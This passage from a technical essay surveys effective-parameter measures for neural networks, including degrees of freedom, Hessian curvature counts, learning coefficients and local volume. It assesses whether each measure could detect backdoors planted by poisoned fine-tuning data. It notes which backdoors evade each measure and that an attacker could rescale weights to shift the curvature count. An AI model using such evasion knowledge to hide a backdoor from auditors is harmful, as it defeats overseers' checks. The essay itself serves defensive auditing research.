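Two interpolators can agree on every training example and still differ greatly elsewhere. For example, one may change smoothly between the training inputs while the other fluctuates sharply. The classical count doesn't capture this difference because it is based only on new labels for the old inputs. Patil and colleagues therefore define random-X degrees of freedom, a version based on new, randomly drawn inputs, which statisticians call X.

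They begin by measuring the model's optimism on fresh inputs, which is its error there minus its training error. They then ask how many features an ordinary regression would need to have the same optimism. For a regression on *d* normally distributed features, with the right model and *n* training examples, the optimism is

σ² × [*d*/*n* + *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1)]

A model's random-X count is the value of *d* that matches its optimism. In practice, one can estimate the error on fresh inputs by cross-validation. The noise variance is harder to estimate, so one can use the error of the best available model in its place.

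Three models that each fit 100 labels exactly, with a noise variance of 1, all have 100 classical degrees of freedom. If their errors on fresh inputs are 1.5, 2 and 10.9, the formula gives random-X counts of about 50, 58 and 90. The count can never exceed 99, so large differences in error between very complex models produce only small differences in the count.

Patil and colleagues demonstrate the measure by fitting regressions with 1 to 300 features to 100 samples. Beyond 100 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the labels exactly, and the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The error on fresh inputs falls at first, rises to a peak at around 100 features, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The classical count climbs to 100 and stays there. One version of the random-X count falls after 100 features, so the larger regressions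 are less complex by this measure. The model with the best predictions has more features than samples but a fairly low count.

The version that goes down is called intrinsic. To calculate it, Patil and colleagues replace the real labels with pure noise and measure how closely the training procedure fits the noise. It is a poor backdoor detector because the calculation never uses the poisoned labels. It could still use poisoned inputs, but a clean control trained on the same prompts would get the same count.

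The other version, called emergent, keeps the real labels, so it includes the model's systematic errors as well as its response to noise. This is more promising, but the result depends on which fresh inputs are used. A well-made backdoor hardly changes the error on clean inputs, so if the poisoned and clean models also fit their training labels equally well, their counts will be almost the same. Adding triggered inputs with the attacker's labels doesn't help much, because a model with a reliable backdoor predicts those labels too. The error would rise clearly only on triggered inputs labelled with the correct answers. Patil and colleagues show how to separate out the part of a count that comes from testing on a different kind of input, and a researcher with triggered inputs could apply this method to them.

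A high random-X count isn't a sign of a bad model, either. In one of their simulations, designed to suit random forests (averages of many decision trees), the best forest had a much higher count than the two alternatives and predicted more accurately.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, propose a related measure that does not use prediction error. It applies to methods whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and it measures how concentrated those weights are. For any chosen set of inputs, they sum the squared weights behind each prediction, average these sums over the inputs and multiply by *n*. A prediction that averages *k* labels equally gives *n*/*k*, as in the nearest-neighbour example. On an interpolator's training inputs, each prediction puts all its weight on one label, so the count is again always *n*, but it can vary on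 new inputs.

This version looks useful for studying backdoors. If a model trained on 10,000 examples averaged the labels of 1,000 similar examples for a clean input, but only those of the 250 poisoned examples for a triggered one, the count would be 10 on clean inputs and 40 on triggered ones. Real networks won't divide their training data so neatly, and Curth and colleagues tested only regression, decision trees and boosting. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to small neural networks trained to tell cats from dogs, and reports that larger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen images. A researcher who has the trigger could use this extended measure to compare clean and triggered inputs.

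### What an auditor would need

All of these counts describe a training procedure applied to a dataset, not a finished set of weights. A procedure that ignores its labels and always returns the same stored model has zero classical degrees of freedom, even if that model contains a backdoor, because its predictions don't depend on the labels. The classical count therefore cannot be computed from the finished weights alone.

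The measures are better suited to an organisation that fine-tunes a model itself on data it doesn't fully trust, because it has the labels and can train again. Ye's procedure needs hundreds or thousands of refits, which would still take far too much compute for a large language model, but Gao and Jojic's single extra run might be feasible. The organisation could fine-tune once on the suspect data and once on trusted answers to the same prompts, repeat both runs with slightly altered labels, and compare the two effective parameter counts.

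Precision would be the main difficulty. For an ordinary regression with 1,000 parameters, one random perturbation of the labels gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 45, while a backdoor might add only one degree of freedom. Using the same perturbation for the suspect and the trusted data would cancel much of this error if the two runs were otherwise alike. Gao and Jojic used this method to compare different networks on one dataset. Still, Zhou and Landsittel had standard errors of up to 3.7 after 1,000 fits, on networks with at most 101 parameters.

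The count is also least sensitive to the kind of backdoor an auditor would be looking for. Poisoned examples that the model memorises one at a time raise the count a lot, but examples that teach a simple, consistent rule raise it very little, and the consistent rule makes the more reliable backdoor. None of these studies tried to detect a backdoor.

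## Counting the weight directions that the data pin down

The curvature count is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data constrain more strongly than weight decay does. It is calculated from how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. An examiner who has only a finished model and some inputs can measure this, even though they cannot retrain the model on altered labels.

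### From curvature to a count

From a minimum of the training loss, a small step in any direction either raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step's size or leaves it unchanged. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of weights, gives the steepness of this rise. For a network with *k* weights, the Hessian has *k* perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions whose curvatures act independently. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, λ. The data determine the network's position precisely along directions where λ is large, while nearby positions fit equally well along directions where λ is zero.

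MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, compared each eigenvalue with a prior strength, α, which expresses how strongly one expects the weights to be close to zero before seeing any data. Weight decay has the same effect in training. Suppose the data alone would favour the value *w*\* along some direction. Training with weight decay then minimises

½λ(*w* − *w*\*)² + ½α*w*²

Setting the slope to zero gives *w* = *w*\* × λ/(λ + α). The fraction is close to 1 if the data dominate and close to 0 if the prior does. The curvature count, which MacKay called γ, is the sum of these fractions:

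γ = λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + λ₂/(λ₂ + α) + … + λₖ/(λₖ + α)

The table works this out for a model with four parameters.

| Eigenvalue | Fraction if α = 0.1 | Fraction if α = 1 | Fraction if α = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Curvature count | 3.40 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

With a prior strength of 1, the model has about 2.49 effective parameters out of 4.

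### The same number as ridge regression

For ridge regression, the curvature count equals the classical degrees of freedom. Put the input features in a table *X*, with one row per example. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus α times the sum of the squared coefficients, and its fitted values are

*ŷ* = *X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *X*ᵀ is *X* with rows and columns exchanged and *I* is the identity matrix. Everything in front of *y* is the hat matrix. Moving the first *X* to the end of the product leaves the trace unchanged, so the trace of the hat matrix equals that of (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*. Along an eigenvector of *X*ᵀ*X* with eigenvalue λ, this matrix multiplies by λ/(λ + α), so its trace is γ. And *X*ᵀ*X* is the Hessian of half the squared error.

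The labels *y* do not appear in *X*ᵀ*X*, so a ridge regression trained on poisoned labels has the same count as one trained on correct labels for the same inputs. In a neural network, the curvature also depends on the trained weights, so the labels can affect the count indirectly. Any difference in count between a backdoored model and a benign fine-tune trained on the same prompts must come from this indirect effect.

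### Moody's count and the Bayesian count

Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, extended the link between complexity and misleading training error to nonlinear networks with weight decay. As in ordinary regression, the expected gap between test and training error is 2σ²/*n* times a count. Moody's count measures how much a small change in each label would shift the prediction for that same example by moving the weights, given the curvature. If the network is close to linear in its weights, the count reduces to the sum of λ/(λ + α). In an experiment on a sum of three S-shaped functions, with 50 training examples, Moody found that the full count matched the actual gap in error, while the simple sum did so only under very strong weight decay. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, treats Moody's count as identical to this sum, which is true only of the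 simplified version. MacKay also notes that Moody's error estimate assumes the test inputs are at the same places as the training inputs, which fails for very flexible models.

*Bayesian Measures of Model Complexity and Fit* (Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues, 2002) gives a Bayesian count that uses random draws of plausible parameters instead of the Hessian. The count is the average deviance (minus twice the log-likelihood) over the draws, minus the deviance at the average parameters. In a linear model with normally distributed noise and known variances, it equals the trace of the hat matrix, so the four-parameter example again gives 2.49. But the count depends on how the model is parameterized, and it can be negative when the average parameters summarize the draws poorly. In one of the paper's examples, the data make two values, 0 and 3, equally likely. Their average is 1.5, and the count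 is about −0.05. Neural networks are prone to this problem because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, and averaging the two versions can give a network that behaves like neither.

### What the count tracks in deep networks

Maddox and colleagues applied MacKay's count to modern networks. They claimed that among networks with low training loss, those with lower counts predict better because they compress the data into fewer directions. In image classifiers of different widths, they found a correlation of 0.94 between the count and the test loss. The count tracked the second fall in test loss, after the double descent peak. When they varied depth as well as width, the correlation was 0.93. An alternative measure based only on the size of the weights did about as well after a log transform, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

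They also tested whether moving the weights along flat directions changes a network's behaviour. In a 2,181-parameter network that separated points on a spiral, they moved the weights a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions, and the network classified every point as before. Moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes. This is good evidence that, near a trained network, high curvature identifies the directions that affect its behaviour. The evidence on counting those directions is weaker, because the width experiment used only the 100 largest eigenvalues, which capped the count at 100.

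Later work supports the idea that most directions are redundant, but suggests that the number of the others depends on simple counts of inputs and outputs. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) examines an image classifier with 410,880 parameters and attributes most of its flat directions to approximate symmetries, which are ways of changing one layer and compensating in the next. After the images were rescaled so that about 100 input directions had substantial variation, a linear version of the network predicted 900 steep directions, or 100 inputs times 9 independent outputs (the probabilities of the ten classes must add up to 1). Apart from nine outliers, the steepest 900 directions in the real network lay almost entirely outside the symmetries.

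By this arithmetic, the number of steep directions depends mainly on the dimensions of the inputs and outputs, so it is a poor measure of what the network has learned. A trigger that added one new input direction could add up to nine steep directions, but only if the examiner measured curvature on triggered inputs, because dormant parts of the network have zero curvature on clean inputs.

Other studies question whether the count has a natural value. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) tested a simpler measure, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. It worked for networks whose units compute polynomials, if there were enough hidden units. With a common S-shaped unit, every eigenvalue was non-zero, so the measure equalled the total number of parameters. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) found that a network with about 270,000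 parameters had a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail with no clear cut-off. By contrast, Maddox and colleagues had described a gap between large and negligible eigenvalues, which would make the choice of α less important.

### Estimating the count for a large model

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, far too many to store. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that finding all its eigenvalues exactly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix, or estimate the Hessian's eigenvalues without constructing the full matrix.

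The usual replacement for the Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix. One part of the Hessian describes how the weights move the outputs, and the other depends on the remaining errors and on how the outputs curve. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part. Kühn and Rosenow explain that the discarded part vanishes when the outputs match the labels exactly. For the usual losses, including the one for language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to the weights. It does not require labels, which suits an examiner without the training data. But it saves little computation on its own, because it is as large as the Hessian and about as slow to multiply by a vector.

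Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes the Fisher matrix small enough to handle. It treats each weight matrix separately and describes its curvature with two smaller tables, one for the activity entering the matrix and one for the gradients at its output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the exact block of the Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries, while the two tables have about 34 million in total. Each approximate eigenvalue is the product of one eigenvalue from each table, so the count is easy to compute. Most of the computation goes into running the model forwards and backwards over a sample of text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used about 20 million tokens for models with up to 7 billion parameters.

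K-FAC ignores all interactions between layers, which may be a serious omission for a backdoor that detects its trigger in early layers and acts in late ones. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested a similar simplification by multiplying the Hessian by a random vector with and without these interactions. Leaving them out gave an average error of 94% in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, the error was 121%, and the two products pointed in almost unrelated directions. Numerical noise may explain part of the larger model's result, since two unrelated noisy vectors would disagree in much the same way. Neither test measured the error in an effective parameter count.

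Stochastic Lanczos quadrature keeps the interactions and never builds the matrix.

1. Draw a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along it, compute the gradient of the loss each time, and divide the difference by the distance between the two points. This gives the Hessian multiplied by the direction.
3. Remove the parts of the result that lie along earlier directions, and repeat step 2 with what is left.
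4. After *m* rounds, collect the overlaps between the directions and their products in an *m*-by-*m* table. Its eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian, and its eigenvectors show what share of the spectrum lies near each.
5. Average λ/(λ + α) using these shares and multiply by the number of weights. Repeat with new random directions and average the results.

Each multiplication takes about as much computation as two gradients over the chosen text. *WinQ* (2026), a study of training language models with low-precision weights, used 200,000 tokens of text. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) reported that nobody had published a full Hessian spectrum for a model above 7 billion parameters. Within a year, Granziol and Juarev had estimated one for an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, although with only 10 rounds and passages of 64 tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one multiplication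 over 64 passages took 9.4 seconds on eight graphics processors. At that speed, ten random directions with 100 rounds each would take about 2.6 hours.

The amount of text seems to matter less than the step size. For a 160-million-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times more text hardly changed the spectrum, but that steps much smaller or larger than the best size hid its large eigenvalues altogether.

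An estimate that is practical to compute may still be too imprecise to detect a backdoor. If the true count is a million, a single random direction can give an error with a standard deviation of up to about 1,400, and averaging over ten directions reduces that to about 450. Using the same random directions for both models would cancel some of this error. The near-zero eigenvalues are also a problem, because step 5 multiplies the average fraction by the number of weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, an error of one millionth in that fraction changes the count by 8,000. A backdoor that adds even a few thousand directions could go undetected because of these errors.

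### Three choices that change the answer

In the four-parameter example, each tenfold reduction in the prior strength α adds about one to the count, because the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with one in each tenfold range. *Optimization and variability can coexist* describes a tail of eigenvalues that are also almost evenly spaced on that scale. If such a tail has 1,000 eigenvalues in each tenfold range, dividing α by ten adds about 1,000 effective parameters without any change to the network.

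MacKay chooses the α that makes the data most probable, which satisfies α = γ/(sum of the squared weights). This is reasonable for a single model, but applying it separately to a base model and a fine-tuned model would give each its own α, and the counts could differ for that reason alone. A fair comparison therefore needs the same α for both.

The count also depends on the scale of the loss. Suppose 250 of 10,000 training examples contain a trigger, and a feature that doesn't overlap with the others is 1 when the trigger is present. With a squared-error loss summed over the examples, the trigger direction has an eigenvalue of 250 and adds 0.996 to the count when α is 1. With the average loss and the same α, the eigenvalue is 0.025 and the direction adds only 0.024. An examiner who switches from sums to averages must also divide α by the number of examples to keep the count the same.

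Many networks use ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but this rescaling changes the curvature and so can change the count. For example, a network with one input, equal to 1, and one ReLU, with a weight of 1 on each side, has only one non-zero Gauss-Newton eigenvalue under a squared-error loss. That eigenvalue is 1² + 1² = 2, which gives a count of 0.67 when α is 1. With weights of 10 and 0.1, the eigenvalue is 100.01 and the count is 0.99.

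Maddox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare only networks with the same parameterisation. This restriction only partly solves the problem, because the two versions of the small network have the same architecture. Fine-tuning could shift the balance between layers by accident, and an attacker could rescale the weights on purpose to raise or lower the count.

**Negative eigenvalues.** The formula assumes that the network is at a minimum, where no eigenvalue is negative. Large models usually aren't at a minimum, especially on text outside their training data. Granziol and Juarev found extremely large negative eigenvalues when they measured the 120-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text. Negative eigenvalues contribute amounts that make no sense as numbers of parameters. With α equal to 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes −1 to the count, −0.9 contributes −9, and −2 contributes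 +2.

One remedy is to add a constant to every eigenvalue so that the lowest becomes zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* does this to obtain an upper bound, where the shift is acceptable, but it would make a count of effective parameters far too high. If the lowest eigenvalue were −1, every zero eigenvalue would become 1 and contribute 0.5, adding billions to the count for a large model. The Gauss-Newton matrix is better because its eigenvalues are never negative for the usual losses. Even then, the count describes the loss only near the trained weights, and directions with no curvature there can still affect the loss further away.

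### Separating memorised from general computation

A backdoor learned from a few hundred examples is a narrow piece of computation inside a model that mostly does other things. The closest evidence on how such computation appears in the curvature comes from work on memorised text. Merullo and colleagues argue that memorisation shows up as low curvature when averaged over many examples, even though earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved. Each memorised passage depends on its own sharp directions, which are flat for nearly all other text, so they almost vanish from the average and add little to the curvature count. Mechanisms that many inputs share keep a moderate curvature.

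Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public training data. They used K-FAC to split the weight matrices of the feed-forward layers into components and ranked these by average curvature. In one layer, the half with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. They then edited two weight matrices in each of three layers, keeping only the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature.

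Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete only 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, whereas a competing method that learns from examples of the text to be forgotten left 60% intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

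The effect on other abilities depended on how specialised they were. The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original model's on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with the source text provided, 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

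The test on an image classifier was cleaner because Merullo and colleagues had given random labels to 10% of its training images. Before the edit, the model repeated the false label for 81.6% of these images and classified 10.5% correctly. After the edit, it repeated the false label for 3.5% and classified 66.5% correctly, so it had kept the ability to recognise them despite memorising the false labels.

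Curvature may not be essential to these results. A simpler edit, which removed the smallest components of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, though it recovered fewer correct labels in the image classifier (58.9%). Merullo and colleagues also used known memorised text to choose which layers to edit, so the method still needs some knowledge of what to look for.

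Some related studies measure curvature with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that input curvature can show that an image generator is already memorising much of its training set, but not exactly when memorisation began or which images it copies most often.

Merullo and colleagues did not test backdoors, which probably fall between memorised passages and general skills in curvature. Poisoned examples that teach one rule share a mechanism, so their curvatures should add up in the same directions. But if 250 of 10,000 examples contain the trigger, and the mechanism is inactive on the rest, its average curvature is one fortieth of its curvature on triggered inputs. A curvature count over the whole dataset could therefore give it little weight. Looking specifically at the flattest components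 might be more sensitive, although the arithmetic results show that harmless skills also depend on them.

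## Measuring the volume of equivalent weights around a network

The curvature count misses weights whose effect on the loss is flat at first and steep further out. If the loss is *w*⁴, for example, its second derivative at *w* = 0 is zero, so the weight adds nothing to the count, even though changing it enough would ruin the network. Volume measures include such weights. They estimate how much room the weights have to vary while the network performs almost as well, or behaves almost the same.

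### How fast the volume shrinks

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, whose best value is zero, and its loss may rise by up to a small amount ε. If the loss is *w*², the weight can lie anywhere between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2√ε. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup>.

| Loss | Width if ε = 0.01 | Width if ε = 0.0001 | Width if ε = 0.000001 | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
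| *w*² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 1/4 |

The exponent in the last column is the learning coefficient. It is lower for *w*⁴ because the permitted range shrinks more slowly as the tolerance gets stricter.

If a network has *d* weights and the loss rises quadratically in every direction, the permitted region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε<sup>*d*/2</sup>. The learning coefficient is this exponent, *d*/2, however steeply the loss rises in each direction. Doubling it gives an effective parameter count, in which a weight that affects the loss quadratically counts as 1, a weight *w* that affects it as *w*⁴ counts as 1/2, and a weight that doesn't affect it counts as 0.

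In neural networks, redundancy usually comes from weights that act together. The simplest case is a network with two layers of one weight each, which multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to *a*²*b*², which is small whenever either weight is small. The permitted region is a cross along the two axes, and its volume shrinks roughly as ε<sup>1/2</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two ordinary weights, it would shrink as ε<sup>1</sup>, so this network has one effective parameter despite having two weights. Its curvature count is zero at *a* = *b* = 0, where every second derivative of *a*²*b*² is zero.

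Sumio Watanabe derived the general law as part of singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights give the same function. Lau and colleagues adapted it to the region around one trained network. In Watanabe's theory, the learning coefficient replaces *d*/2 in standard formulas that account for model complexity. For example, the expected excess error of a Bayesian model on new data is approximately the learning coefficient divided by the number of training examples. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe the coefficient more intuitively as the number of extra bits of information about the weights needed to halve an already small error, which is 500 bits for a network with 1,000 ordinary weights.

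Unlike the curvature count, the learning coefficient does not change when weights are rescaled. In the earlier example of a single ReLU with two weights, it is 1/2 before and after the rescaling. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change stretches volumes by a limited factor, which alters the constant in front of ε but not the exponent. An attacker therefore could not hide a backdoor from an exact measurement by rescaling layers.

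However, the coefficient measures complexity relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that outputs *w*⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − *w*⁸) times a random lookup table. The simple function has a coefficient of 1/2. The lookup table, which the model outputs at *w* = 0, has a coefficient of only 1/16 because the output barely changes as *w* moves away from zero. Real networks are less contrived, but the example shows that complicated behaviour can have a low coefficient if the architecture makes it easy to represent. A backdoor that is easy for a transformer to represent could also have a low coefficient.

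Mathematicians have exact values of the learning coefficient for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, small neural networks, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear in between. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient for a language model.

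### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Measuring the volume at several tolerances would be a direct approach, but it is impractical with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander randomly near their trained values and measure how much the loss rises on average:

estimated coefficient = *nβ* × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *β* is the inverse temperature. The probability of visiting a point is proportional to e<sup>−*nβ* × loss</sup>, so a larger *nβ* keeps the samples closer to the bottom of the valley.

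The one-weight examples show why this works. If the loss is *w*², the samples follow a bell curve and their average loss is 1/(2*nβ*), which gives 1/2 when multiplied by *nβ*. If the loss is *w*⁴, the average loss is 1/(4*nβ*), which gives 1/4. Both results match the exponents in the table.

In Watanabe's theory, the recommended *β* is 1/ln *n*. With a million examples, *nβ* is then about 72,000, and the loss of a network with a learning coefficient of 1,000 would rise by about 0.014 on average. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the practical estimator depends on *n* and *β* only through their product.

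The sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, resembles ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Calculate the loss and its gradient on a small random batch of examples.
3. Take a small step that combines three movements: downhill on the loss, back towards the trained weights, and a random amount in every direction.
4. Record the loss and repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
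5. Discard the early part of the run, average the remaining losses, subtract the loss of the trained weights and multiply by *nβ*.

The pull towards the starting point keeps the sampler from moving into a different valley in the loss. If the sampler finds a region with a lower loss than the trained weights, the estimate can become negative. But if the pull is too strong, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend a strength between 1 and 10 in difficult cases.

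For a quadratic loss, it is possible to calculate the effect of the pull exactly. A direction with curvature *h* contributes

½ × *h*/(*h* + *g*/*nβ*)

where *g* is the strength of the pull. This is half of MacKay's fraction, with *g*/*nβ* as the prior strength α. Around a quadratic minimum, then, doubling the estimate gives the curvature count. The earlier four-parameter model had a curvature count of 2.49 when α was 1, so the sampler would give about 1.24 if *g* equalled *nβ*. The sampler adds information only if the loss is not quadratic in the region it covers, as with *w*⁴ or *a*²*b*². It also inherits a weakness of the curvature count, since a different pull or temperature can change the answer without any change to the network.

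**Burn-in.** At first the sampler is close to the trained weights, so the loss is too low. The loss rises as the sampler spreads out, then levels off. The average has to exclude the steps before it levels off, known as burn-in. In their experiments on deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues ran the sampler for 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept only the last tenth. They warn that even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean the estimate is much too low.

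**Step size.** Small steps may never spread the samples far enough, which makes the estimate too low. Large steps cause numerical errors, which make the estimate too high or cause the weights to diverge. As a check, Lau and colleagues calculate how often an exact sampler would accept the same steps, and aim for an average acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. Larger networks need smaller steps and therefore longer runs. One common refinement sets each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on networks with known coefficients, and one of this kind performed best. No theorem guarantees that any of the five converges for neural networks.

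Like the formula for the curvature count, this one assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum, which may not be true of a fine-tuned model. If the loss still slopes at those weights, the sampler drifts downhill and the average rise in loss becomes negative. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the size of this error for a loss with a constant slope. With *nβ* = 1,000, a slope of 0.1 and a pull that limits the typical movement in each direction to 0.01, the formula gives −1, although the loss has no curvature.

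Another estimator multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (*nβ*)². It also gives the learning coefficient at a true minimum, and it doesn't need the loss of the trained weights. On the same straight slope, however, it gives +1, which is still wrong, though not negative. The variance also includes noise from using different batches of examples. In small networks trained to recognise digits, Cai estimated that this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training, and removed it by evaluating each sampled network on several batches.

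The base model is not at a minimum of the loss on the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning can still improve it. Part of any difference between the estimates before and after fine-tuning could therefore come from the slope of the loss at the base model's weights.

Ordinary training choices also affect the coefficient. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each training step into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient, although most networks reached a training loss of zero. As with degrees of freedom, a benign fine-tune is therefore a useful control only if its training settings match those of the suspect model.

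### The link to compression

If a network can tolerate large changes to its weights, it should be possible to store those weights imprecisely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* turns this idea into a theorem about sending data in two parts. The sender first describes a setting of the weights and then uses the resulting model to compress the data. More precise weights make a better model but take longer to describe. With *n* examples, a sensible tolerance for the extra loss is about 1/*n*, and the cost of describing the weights to that tolerance is approximately

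learning coefficient × log₂ *n* bits

For 1,000 ordinary weights and a million examples, this is about 10,000 bits. If redundancy reduces the learning coefficient from 500 to 100, it falls to about 2,000 bits. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution of the data exactly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues also say that their framework does not yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning, which limits what we can prove with it about a newly installed backdoor.

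They use a less formal argument for practical compression, in which a computer rounds every weight to the nearest point on a grid. The loss stays within the tolerance only if the grid is fine enough for a whole grid cell to fit in the permitted region. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of bits needed for each weight is

(learning coefficient/*d*) × log₂(1/ε)

With two weights and a tolerance of 1/256, a coefficient of 1 requires 8 bits in total, while a coefficient of 1/4 requires 2.

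*Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests the prediction on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. The researchers took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated coefficients needed more levels, and the relationship was close to linear (R² of at least 0.98) after the researchers left out some stages of training. The relationship was weaker for another kind of compression, which replaces each weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. For the largest model, the compression limit seemed to stop changing late in training even though the coefficient kept rising.

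This is reasonable evidence that the estimates measure something real about the weights. But the coefficient and the number of levels both tend to rise during training, so some of the correlation may be due only to training time. The evidence would be more convincing if the same relationship held among models trained for equally long on different data.

The agreement is also limited to the trend. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. For a coefficient of 500 and a billion weights, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, whereas distinguishing two values of a weight takes a full bit. The sampler settings may explain part of the mismatch. The researchers used *nβ* = 30 and a pull of 300. For a quadratic loss, these settings correspond to a prior strength of 10 and leave out most directions with a curvature far below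 that. At *nβ* = 30, an estimated coefficient of 100 also implies an average rise in loss of 3.3, which would increase a model's perplexity 28-fold, so the sampled weights are hardly equivalent to the trained ones. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic and rely on comparisons made with fixed settings.

If compressibility reflects effective parameters, a backdoored model should tolerate slightly less rounding than a benign fine-tune before its behaviour changes. An examiner could test this with little compute and without a sampler. However, damage to a dormant backdoor would not change the loss on clean inputs, and damage to a small mechanism would be hard to distinguish from the effects of rounding every other weight.

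### Estimating local volume from random directions

Scherlis and Belrose define a trained network's local volume as the probability that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to set its starting weights would produce almost the same behaviour. A lower probability means the network is more complex, because it takes more information to pick it out from the alternatives.

The difference in behaviour is the divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs. The usual cutoff is 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a model that gives each of two words a 50% chance differs by about 0.01 nats from one that gives them 57% and 43%. The comparison does not require a set of correct answers. A network's divergence from itself is always zero, so the comparison works for any network, whether or not fine-tuning reached a minimum.

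The basic algorithm is fairly simple:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights along it and search for the distance at which the outputs diverge by 0.01 nats. The search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the answer.
3. Convert the distance into a volume. With *d* weights, ordinary volume is proportional to the distance raised to the power *d*.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the volumes and take the logarithm.

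This procedure can fail for ordinary volume because some regions are infinitely large. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the output. Weighting volume by the starting distribution solves this, because very large weights are very unlikely under it. In step 3, Scherlis and Belrose therefore add up this probability along each direction, instead of using the distance alone.

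The large number of weights makes the average hard to estimate. If one direction in a network with 31 million weights reaches 1% further than another, it contributes 1.01<sup>31,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>134,000</sup>, times as much ordinary volume. In practice, the longest distance in the sample almost entirely determines the average, and the sample usually misses far longer ones.

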